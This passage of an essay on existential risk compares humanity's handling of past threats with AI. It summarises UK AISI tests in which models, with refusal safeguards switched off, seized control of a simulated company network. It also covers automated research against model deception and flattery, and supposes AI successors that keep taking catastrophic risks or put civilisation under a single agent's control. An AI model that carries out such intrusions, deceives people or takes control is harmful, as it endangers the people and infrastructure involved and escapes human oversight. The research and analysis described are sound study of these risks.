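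NASA has therefore demonstrated, on a small scale, one of the abilities needed to prevent an extinction. The danger was already small. Bostrom puts the chance of an impact by a body at least a kilometre across at about 1 in 5,000 per century, and most such impacts would leave survivors. The rough figure for extinction in the year of the Cuban missile crisis is higher, at 1 in 3,000, so removing a century of asteroid risk would not make up for one more crisis like that.

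### What separates the good cases from the bad

Warning time explains much of the difference. Astronomers can predict the path of a large asteroid decades ahead, and CFCs did their damage slowly enough for scientists to measure it and governments to debate it. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and an engineered virus might spread for weeks before doctors recognised it. When the warning is shorter than the time needed to respond, people have to prepare the response in advance, even though many of them will doubt the danger.

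The number of producers only partly explains how well people have managed a threat. A few dozen chemical companies made almost all the CFCs, which helped governments regulate them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but people have managed that threat much less well. Having few producers made it easier to stop the bomb from spreading, because enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide. It did not lead the countries that already had the bomb to give it up, with rare exceptions such as South Africa. Pathogens pose the opposite problem, since thousands of laboratories have some of the relevant skills and none of them stands out.

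Chemical companies could replace CFCs at an affordable cost, and some expected to profit from the substitutes. Governments also used trade restrictions to punish countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol. Nuclear states see no easy substitute for the power to deter an enemy. Biologists have no easy substitute for the experiments that show how viruses infect cells, because vaccine developers need that knowledge.

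Rivalry does the most damage when a state gains if the danger persists. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but could work together to eradicate smallpox, because no government wanted it in its own cities. But the Soviet Union wanted germ weapons that its enemies lacked, so it signed a ban on them and broke it. The number of warheads and the secrecy about them did not result from either side being unintelligent.

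More scientific skill would have helped with some of these threats much more than with others. Better vaccines would have ended smallpox sooner, better telescopes would have found the asteroids sooner, and a chemist who asked in 1930 where CFCs end up might have prevented any damage to the ozone layer. With nuclear weapons, the missing part was agreement between governments. Scientists warned early and correctly, and engineers have spent decades on missile defences that a large attack would still overwhelm. Reducing the threat from pathogens takes both skill and agreement. Faster detection and vaccines would shorten the gap between outbreak and defence, but only governments can open one another's laboratories to inspection.

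Successors' greater capability should therefore help most against natural threats and accidents nobody foresaw. It helps less against weapons that their owners want to keep, unless it also makes the owners more willing to cooperate.

### AI as the current case

AI systems are both a threat that people made and the most likely successors, and their development is recent enough for researchers to measure danger and protection as they change. The best independent measurements of danger concern skill at computer attacks, the dangerous ability that testers can most easily score. Breaking into a network falls far short of ending humanity, but networks control power, water, laboratories and perhaps parts of nuclear command.

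The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the government, measures their skill at cyberattacks by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Horizons grow about threefold a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

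Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those six. AISI warns that some of the task lengths are experts' guesses, but it also limited how much text the models could process on each task, so the results understate what they can do. Leaving any one model out of the earlier data keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

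A harder test followed on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in, where the models had to take administrative control of the research department's computers. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

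The test has weaknesses as a guide to real attacks. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than the institute intended. Help Net Security adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. The institute nevertheless regards its results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to design and build, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Risk management starts with finding threats, and in this case the test had fallen behind the models' abilities by the time it was first used.

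Few companies build the most capable models, but others soon catch up. AISI estimates that models anyone can download are now 4 to 7 months behind the leaders in skill at cyberattacks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Restricting access to a leading model therefore gives defenders only months, though they already know much of what to do in that time. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the tools to protect the country "already exist", and he thinks the urgency is new. This part of the problem resembles smallpox in 1950 more than CFCs in 1930, because a remedy exists but people have yet to apply it everywhere.

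Researchers are trying to use AI to make AI safer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* extended this work to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on small models and trying again.

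The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect score:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% on a safety test would have closed half its gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests at once, and the researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

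Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal, however, was only 20%.

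The comparison also favored the agents, because the humans had one attempt and could not revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the result to argue for dividing the work, with agents searching for promising methods and humans refining them. The agents' clearer advantage is price, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

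In the experiment closest to the question of successors, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the stronger model was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on a general index of ability, and it had already received some safety training. The result therefore shows that a model can help align one much like itself, but not whether it could align a far more capable one.

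The two sets of figures have no common unit, so the safety gains can't be subtracted from the danger. A government institute measured the attacks, while the developer's own researchers measured most of the safety gains. The more serious difference is in what each group can measure. An attack succeeds or fails within hours, but Chen and colleagues could work only on misbehaviour for which tests exist. They say their method may miss failures that are new, rare or visible only over days of work. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because capability gives quicker feedback.

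In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what a safe system is and how to measure it, and says that designing the measures is often the hardest part. The August study automated the experiments after humans had chosen the measures. The agents are very good at the equivalent of finding substitutes for a chemical already known to harm the ozone layer, but nobody has yet shown that they can identify such a harm in the first place, as Molina and Rowland did.

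AI looks difficult to manage by the tests that separated the earlier cases. New capabilities arrive within months, weaker versions spread quickly, and no cheap substitute offers the same benefits. Klotz says the fear of being left behind helps drive developers on. Efforts to reach a global agreement are at an early stage. According to The Jakarta Post, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for one and has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

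### What a record without a catastrophe can prove

Humanity's survival since 1945 is only weak evidence that people have successfully managed the threats they made. It rules out only very high yearly risks of extinction, though it can shift our confidence a little between lower ones. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the yearly risk since 1945 has been 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 is about 44% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. Our survival should therefore raise our confidence in the lower risk from 50% to about 69%.

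That is a small gain, even before we account for the fact that only survivors can examine the record. To tell whether skill or luck was responsible, we have to look at how each threat was handled. Scientists predicted that chlorine in the ozone layer would fall if CFC production stopped. Production stopped, and the chlorine fell. Nobody can run a similar check on nuclear deterrence, because each year without a war fits both the theory that deterrence works and the theory that it fails about once a century.

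In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. One can read this near miss as proof that the system had a human safeguard, or that it depended on who was on shift that night, but either way it shows that a false alarm could have led to disaster. A long record with no near misses would be more reassuring, provided that people were looking for them and willing to report them.

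People have a much longer record of managing smaller disasters, and in many fields it is impressive. Epidemics, famines, fires and factory accidents kill a far smaller share of people in rich countries than they did two centuries ago. People learned to reduce these deaths by living through disasters, which nobody could do with an existential one.

Recovery from local disasters also depends on outside help. After an earthquake, doctors and food arrive from unaffected places. A global catastrophe would leave no such places, and it could disable the hospitals, ports and power stations that earlier recoveries relied on. Even many successful recoveries from local disasters therefore don't add up to strong evidence that people would recover from a global one.

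During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists designed vaccines in record time, and factories, airlines and clinics delivered billions of doses. The people who did this work could keep going because the disease killed roughly one in a hundred of those it infected, or fewer, and most of the dead were past working age. If it had killed half of those it infected, many nurses, drivers and engineers would have died or stayed at home, and there might have been nobody to make or deliver the vaccines.

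## Whether protection can grow faster than danger

People have managed some self-made threats since 1945 and failed with others, but that record can't show whether total risk will rise or fall once more capable beings take charge. The argument from the record and the argument from management differ on this point. Two people could agree on today's yearly risk and still expect opposite futures because they disagree about whether protection will grow faster than danger.

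### Four paths from the same starting point

Suppose the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2% today, or 1 in 500. The table applies the survival formula to four paths the risk could take from there. A rise of 1% a year means the risk is multiplied by 1.01 each year, so 0.2% becomes 0.202% after one year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
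|---|---|---|---|
| rises 1% a year | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| stays at 0.2% | 67% | 14% | 0 |
| 1 in 500, then 1 in 501, then 1 in 502, and so on | 71% | 33% | 0 |
| falls 1% a year | 84% | 82% | 82% |

After ten years, the highest of these risks would be about 0.22% and the lowest about 0.18%. Nobody can measure existential risk that finely, so people living in the early years could not tell which path they were on. Yet a civilisation on the rising path is certain to be destroyed within about 625 years, when the yearly risk reaches 100%, while one on the path that falls 1% a year will probably last as long as the universe can support it.

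The risk also falls every year on the path that runs 1 in 500, 1 in 501, 1 in 502, but too slowly for a civilisation to last indefinitely. When yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is close to e^(−X), where X is the sum of all the yearly risks, so a civilisation can last indefinitely only if that sum is finite. If the risk starts at 0.2% and falls 1% a year, each term is 99% of the one before, so the infinite sum is 0.2% ÷ 1%, or 0.2, and the chance of survival is about 82%. On the slower path the sum grows without limit. The first 500 years each have a risk of more than 1 in 1,000, so together they add more than a half. The next 1,000 years each have a risk of more than 1 in 2,000, so they add more than another half. The 2,000 years after that also add more than a half, and the pattern continues.

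Reducing annual existential risk to a low but constant level is not enough for indefinite survival, though it may be enough for most purposes. A civilisation whose risk settled at 1 in 100,000 a year would last another 100,000 years on average.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The arithmetic gives no reason to expect any of these paths. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers a reason, using a model in which growth first makes a society more dangerous and then safer.

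Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world where the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If the risk never falls towards zero as technology advances, catastrophe is certain, and faster progress cannot make it more likely. If the risk eventually falls fast enough, faster progress gets a civilisation through the dangerous levels sooner. Stopping is the worst choice, because the risk then stays at its current level for ever. They imagine a shock that throws the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would go wrong.

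This reasoning favours progress only if safety lies ahead. To explain why it might, they add a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses how much of its possible consumption a society gives up for safety. If T is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, then

consumption = T × x

yearly risk = k × Tᵃ × xᵇ

where k, a and b are positive constants. Higher technology raises the risk, and cutting x lowers it. The cuts could be bans on dangerous production methods, or spending on such things as the early detection of pandemics.

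Protection can then outgrow danger only if b is larger than a. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consumption constant and put all the gains into safety, x halves and so does the risk. But if b is no larger than a, putting all the gains into safety does not lower the risk, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, an eventual catastrophe is similarly unavoidable if danger grows too strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish too quickly.

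A society must be willing to buy safety as well as able to. Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling. When γ is above 1, a poor society accepts every risky technology because it badly needs the consumption. A rich society gains little from more consumption and has a more valuable future to lose, so it spends more and more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises, peaks and then falls as the society grows richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed it as countries developed.

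Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with 2% growth a year, γ at 1.5, a at 1 and b at 2. They start the model in 1949 and set the yearly risk today at about 0.1%. The risk peaks around 2049 and then falls, in the long run by about 0.4% of its own level each year. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

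In this example, x falls by at least 1.2% a year in the long run once the planner starts to act, so a century later people consume at most about 30% of what they could. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo through regulation and through spending that also guards against smaller disasters. Even so, a society on this path would have to give up far more than people do today.

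### What would reverse the result

If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls only in inverse proportion to elapsed time, like the path of 1 in 500, 1 in 501 and so on, and survival is impossible in the long run. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero. With γ at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, that level is 0.5% a year, which gives a civilisation less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

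Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several estimates of γ above 1 for humans. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also considers models of this kind consistent with the data. These estimates come from people at human levels of wealth. An AI system that wanted as many copies of itself as possible, and valued the billionth as much as the first, would have a γ of almost 0. It might be far better than we are at designing protection and still keep taking risks, because its desire for more copies would not diminish. A more patient system would settle at a lower level of risk, but not at zero.

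The result depends on the planner's competence as well as its preferences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner sets safety spending at the best level, given how much it cares about the future, and acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn the result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows. The risk at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². The total risk over time is finite if technology grows slightly slower than linearly, but infinite if it grows slightly faster, which makes catastrophe certain.

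In an online discussion of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter raised a more ordinary kind of failure. States buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and they don't fear it less as they get richer. This objection is serious because a rich country can have both a high γ and a large nuclear arsenal. A planner acting for the whole world would not need the arsenal, but there is no such planner.

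*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says the Kuznets result applies to an economy where humans are still in charge, and tests gentler assumptions about how risk grows when AI transforms the economy. In one version, exponential growth in consumption adds only a constant amount to the risk each year. In another, the risk rises towards a ceiling. Both still give what the paper calls "sharp warnings", which are justified because the yearly risks add up to an infinite sum unless growth stops and the risk falls.

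Safety spending protects the lives that the planner values, so whom it protects also depends on who is in charge. If AI successors controlled the economy and cared only about their own future, their risk of extinction might follow a Kuznets curve without any benefit to humans.

### How much danger growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how growth changes risk, while Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept for growth. His answer depends on the same γ.

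In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has some chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Using it for one more year adds 10% of a year's consumption. The expected loss is the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, and people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and they should shut it down immediately. Jones calls both risk figures made up, but most people are too uncertain about AI to tell whether the risk is closer to 1% or 2%.

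If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should stop once they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the cumulative risk reaches about one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown 57% and the cumulative risk is 4%.

In the other model, people run the whole risk at once, when they first adopt AI. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

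| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk when γ is 2 or 3, because welfare has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because a lower chance of dying from cancer offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe one for one, and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

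Jones also looked at people who give more weight to the distant future. With infinite consumption but no gain in life expectancy, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This figure is so high partly because the birth rate is held constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

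These figures show that a gamble on AI can be worth taking for the people who take it even when it raises existential risk. They don't establish whether AI lowers that risk. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and admits that many people consider extinction worse. The one-time version also omits the yearly risk after AI adoption, which matters most for judging successors.

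### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that other planets might go through the same sequence as ours. Life evolves, intelligence emerges, and science then gives intelligent beings the power to save or kill on a vast scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and pass safely through what Sagan called "the time of perils", while others perish. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, we are in such a period now, and existential risk is high but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

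Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that these beliefs are in tension. If the risk is 20% in every century for ever, a civilisation can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing a disaster in this one saves little. The time of perils hypothesis can reconcile the two beliefs, but only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is extreme. With a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving two dangerous centuries is 64%, but it falls to 11% for ten and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty.

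His central objection resembles the argument from the record. People think the risk is high today because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall must explain what will change.

One proposed explanation is wisdom. Sagan thought humans had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail. If every country merged into one, the government of a country with 5% of the world's people would care for twenty times as many people, and so would value safety at most twenty times as much. For China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad considers even a twentyfold increase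 far too little. But his calculation covers only how much a government values safety. A united world would also lose one of its main reasons for building weapons, so its risk could fall by more than a factor of twenty.

He also doubts that people would escape the danger by settling other planets. Separate settlements would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. An engineered virus could travel on the same ships as the colonists. A civilisation spread across many light years might have years of warning before a danger reached its other settlements, but such a civilisation is millennia away.

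Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but makes three objections to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. First, risk in that version grows with consumption, whereas the threats that most worry people, engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, grow with technology. Second, some safety research, such as work on deflecting asteroids, is dual use. Third, safety is a global public good. Each country would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe and would prefer others to pay for preventing it, and politicians with short terms neglect the distant future.

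Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the early draft. The later model addresses the objection about consumption, because technology now raises the risk directly, but it handles dangerous safety research less well. They assume that safety measures become strong enough to outpace danger (b > a in the model), on the grounds that survival would otherwise be impossible. This is a good reason to study the case where protection wins, but not evidence that we are in it. They concede the objection about public goods almost entirely, since their planner behaves optimally and real governments do not.

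Thorstad's standard is also stricter than the question about successors requires. For a time of perils to justify astronomical values, the later risk must be perhaps 1 in 1,000 per century or less. Successors who cut the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.02% would still face about 2% a century. Thorstad would be right that the time of perils had not ended, but the successors would still have reduced the yearly risk tenfold.

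Thorstad sets aside the most relevant possibility, Bostrom's suggestion that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage existential risks. He says in a footnote that the questions this raises are too difficult for one paper. His case against the other explanations therefore leaves open whether successors could end the time of perils, though it does put the burden of proof on those who expect them to.

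### Risks of waiting and risks of crossing

Creating successors is itself dangerous, but in a different way from living with nuclear weapons. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, an online essay, credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time a civilisation spends in a dangerous condition, so if the yearly risk is small and constant, the total is about twice as large over two centuries as over one. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superhuman AI system, and ends once the change is complete.

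Spending less time in a dangerous state lowers the total risk, but speeding up a dangerous transition may not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world where the danger comes from developing new technologies, as if each were an experiment that might go wrong. If two experiments are as dangerous in the same year as they would be a year apart, speed doesn't change the total risk. Speed raises the total if running them together adds danger, because people have less time to learn from the first, and lowers it if the experiments are safer together. Speed is more likely to help if a planner responds to risk, especially where one safety measure, such as testing sewage for new diseases, covers many experiments at once. In this world, stopping development altogether would be the safest choice.

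But we already live with some dangerous technologies, so stopping is not safe. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Successors combine both kinds of risk. Suppose that creating them carries a one-time 10% risk, and that afterwards they cut the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.02%. The chance of lasting 200 years is

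0.9 × 0.9998²⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Without successors, at a yearly risk of 0.2%, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for 200 years is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. Creating successors that greatly reduce the yearly risk would be much safer for Earth-originating intelligence, even with a 10% risk in the first year, which equals about 50 years of ordinary risk. If successors instead double the yearly risk to 0.4%, the chance falls to about 40%. The 10% covers only outcomes in which all intelligent life from Earth ends or loses its potential. The risk to present humans would also include the chance that successors survive and we do not.

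The break-even point lies where the two courses give the same chance of survival. Successors have to make 0.9 × (1 − s)²⁰⁰ equal to 67%, where s is their yearly risk, so s has to be about 0.147%. That is a cut of roughly a quarter. More generally, if q is the transition risk, r the yearly risk without successors and n the number of years, the cut that successors need to make is approximately

−ln(1 − q) ÷ (r × n)

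The required cut shrinks as the horizon lengthens, from about 53% over 100 years to about 5% over 1,000 years. Over 50 years, even perfectly safe successors are not worth the transition, because humanity has slightly more than a 90% chance of lasting that long without them.

The required cut is small over 200 years, which gives some support to the argument from management. But the result depends on r being as high as 0.2%. If the yearly risk without successors were 0.02%, the chance of lasting 200 years would already be 96%, and no improvement could make up for a 10% transition risk. As with Walker's proposal, the case for creating successors depends on pessimism about a future without them.

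### When to make the transition

Stephen McAleese applied the same trade-off to the timing of AI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Delay gives researchers more time to learn how to align a superintelligent system, which lowers the transition risk. But it also leaves humanity facing other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, for longer without a superintelligence to help. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the others, and to increase the total risk if the danger from AI is comparatively small.

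The best time to make the transition depends on how fast safety research progresses as well as on how large the dangers are. With the same figures as before, if research removes 5% of the remaining transition risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers that risk from 10% to 9.5%. This half-point reduction is larger than the 0.18 points of extra yearly risk, so waiting makes sense. It continues to make sense for about 21 years, by which time the transition risk is about 3.4%. Waiting that long raises the chance of lasting 200 years from 86% to 89%. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, even the first year of waiting adds more risk than it removes, so the best time to make the transition is now.

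Jones notes that it may be optimal to delay AI while people can still lower its risk. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, includes the option of a pause. The original code contained an error, and the corrected code of August 2025 makes a pause optimal for some parameter values.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, judges the timing by the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will otherwise die and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. His models include safety progress, a preference for earlier benefits and the better quality of life superintelligence might bring. He finds that people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. Giving extra weight to those who are worst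 off makes the best date earlier still. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary of the strategy many of the models favour, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment.

In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to serve, and he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

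Bostrom's conclusion is not about existential risk. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online for discussion opens with a note that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left this for future work. The best timing for a person's own survival can differ widely from the timing that minimises existential risk. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and that successors would eliminate those causes. With the figures used above and safety research that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile for that person only while the transition risk is above about 19%. At 10%, someone who cared only about their own survival should want the transition immediately, although civilisation would be safer if everyone waited 21 years.

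## How a successor's situation could differ from ours

The calculations about creating successors all need a figure for the yearly risk that successors would face afterwards, which nobody can observe. The argument from the record supplies one by assuming that successors will repeat our history because, as Klotz claims, danger follows from intelligence itself. But much of the danger humans face comes from circumstances that successors might not share. Billions of people have different motives, their governments cannot force one another to keep promises, and they all live on one planet.

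### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. They cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

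Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why, and others would have found the secret anyway. Before long any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might then have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using constant surveillance and harsh punishments.

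The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
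2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of recognisably human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology threatened extinction, and he defines a separate version for existential catastrophe.

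On this view, the danger comes from combining a technology with a certain kind of society, so beings with a different society could survive a technology that would devastate ours. The most promising difference is in successors' motives, though Bostrom doubts that improving human motives would help much against easy weapons. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use such weapons to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk from them by only 5% or 10%. If it could take anywhere from one attacker to a million to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, with every power of ten in between equally likely, then halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, out of six, and so prevents disaster in about 5% of cases.

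He adds that greatly reducing this risk would require radically re-engineering human nature across the whole world. That is fanciful for humans, but engineers would have to choose or shape the motives of AI successors anyway. If the successors had no apocalyptic residual, none of them would want to use an easy weapon. The engineers would have to succeed every time, however, because one exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and any surviving humans would keep their human motives.

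Successors would also draw from the urn faster. If one major invention in 1,000 is a black ball, a civilisation that makes ten major inventions a year has about a 37% chance of getting through a century without drawing one. At a hundred a year, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Faster inventors would therefore need to leave the semi-anarchic condition much earlier in their history than we do.

Bostrom sees two general ways out of it: extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. At about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that it could help despots stay in power. Successors made of software might be easier to monitor, since a computer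 can record every step a program takes, but someone would still have to understand the record.

### Counting those who could end civilisation

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses a simple model to show why the number of dangerous actors matters. Suppose that N people or machines can each end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation lasts y years is

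(1 − P)^(N × y)

The median lifespan, after which the chance of survival has fallen to half, is approximately

0.69 ÷ (N × P)

The table assumes that each actor has a one in a million chance of ending civilisation in a year.

| Actors able to end civilisation | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years |
| 50,000 | 14 years |
| 180,000 | just under 4 years |

The last row uses the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which is Sotos's rough count of those with the knowledge to make a plague that would end civilisation. If that row were accurate, civilisation would have had about a 14% chance of surviving from 2015 to 2026. Our survival is therefore some evidence that fewer people have the ability than it assumes, or that each is less likely to use it.

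Sotos recognises that ending civilisation may take money as well as knowledge. If it took $1 billion, about 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and a civilisation's median lifespan would be 251 years. If just one of those people or families had a 15% chance of ending civilisation each year, the median would fall to about four years, so a single very dangerous actor can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

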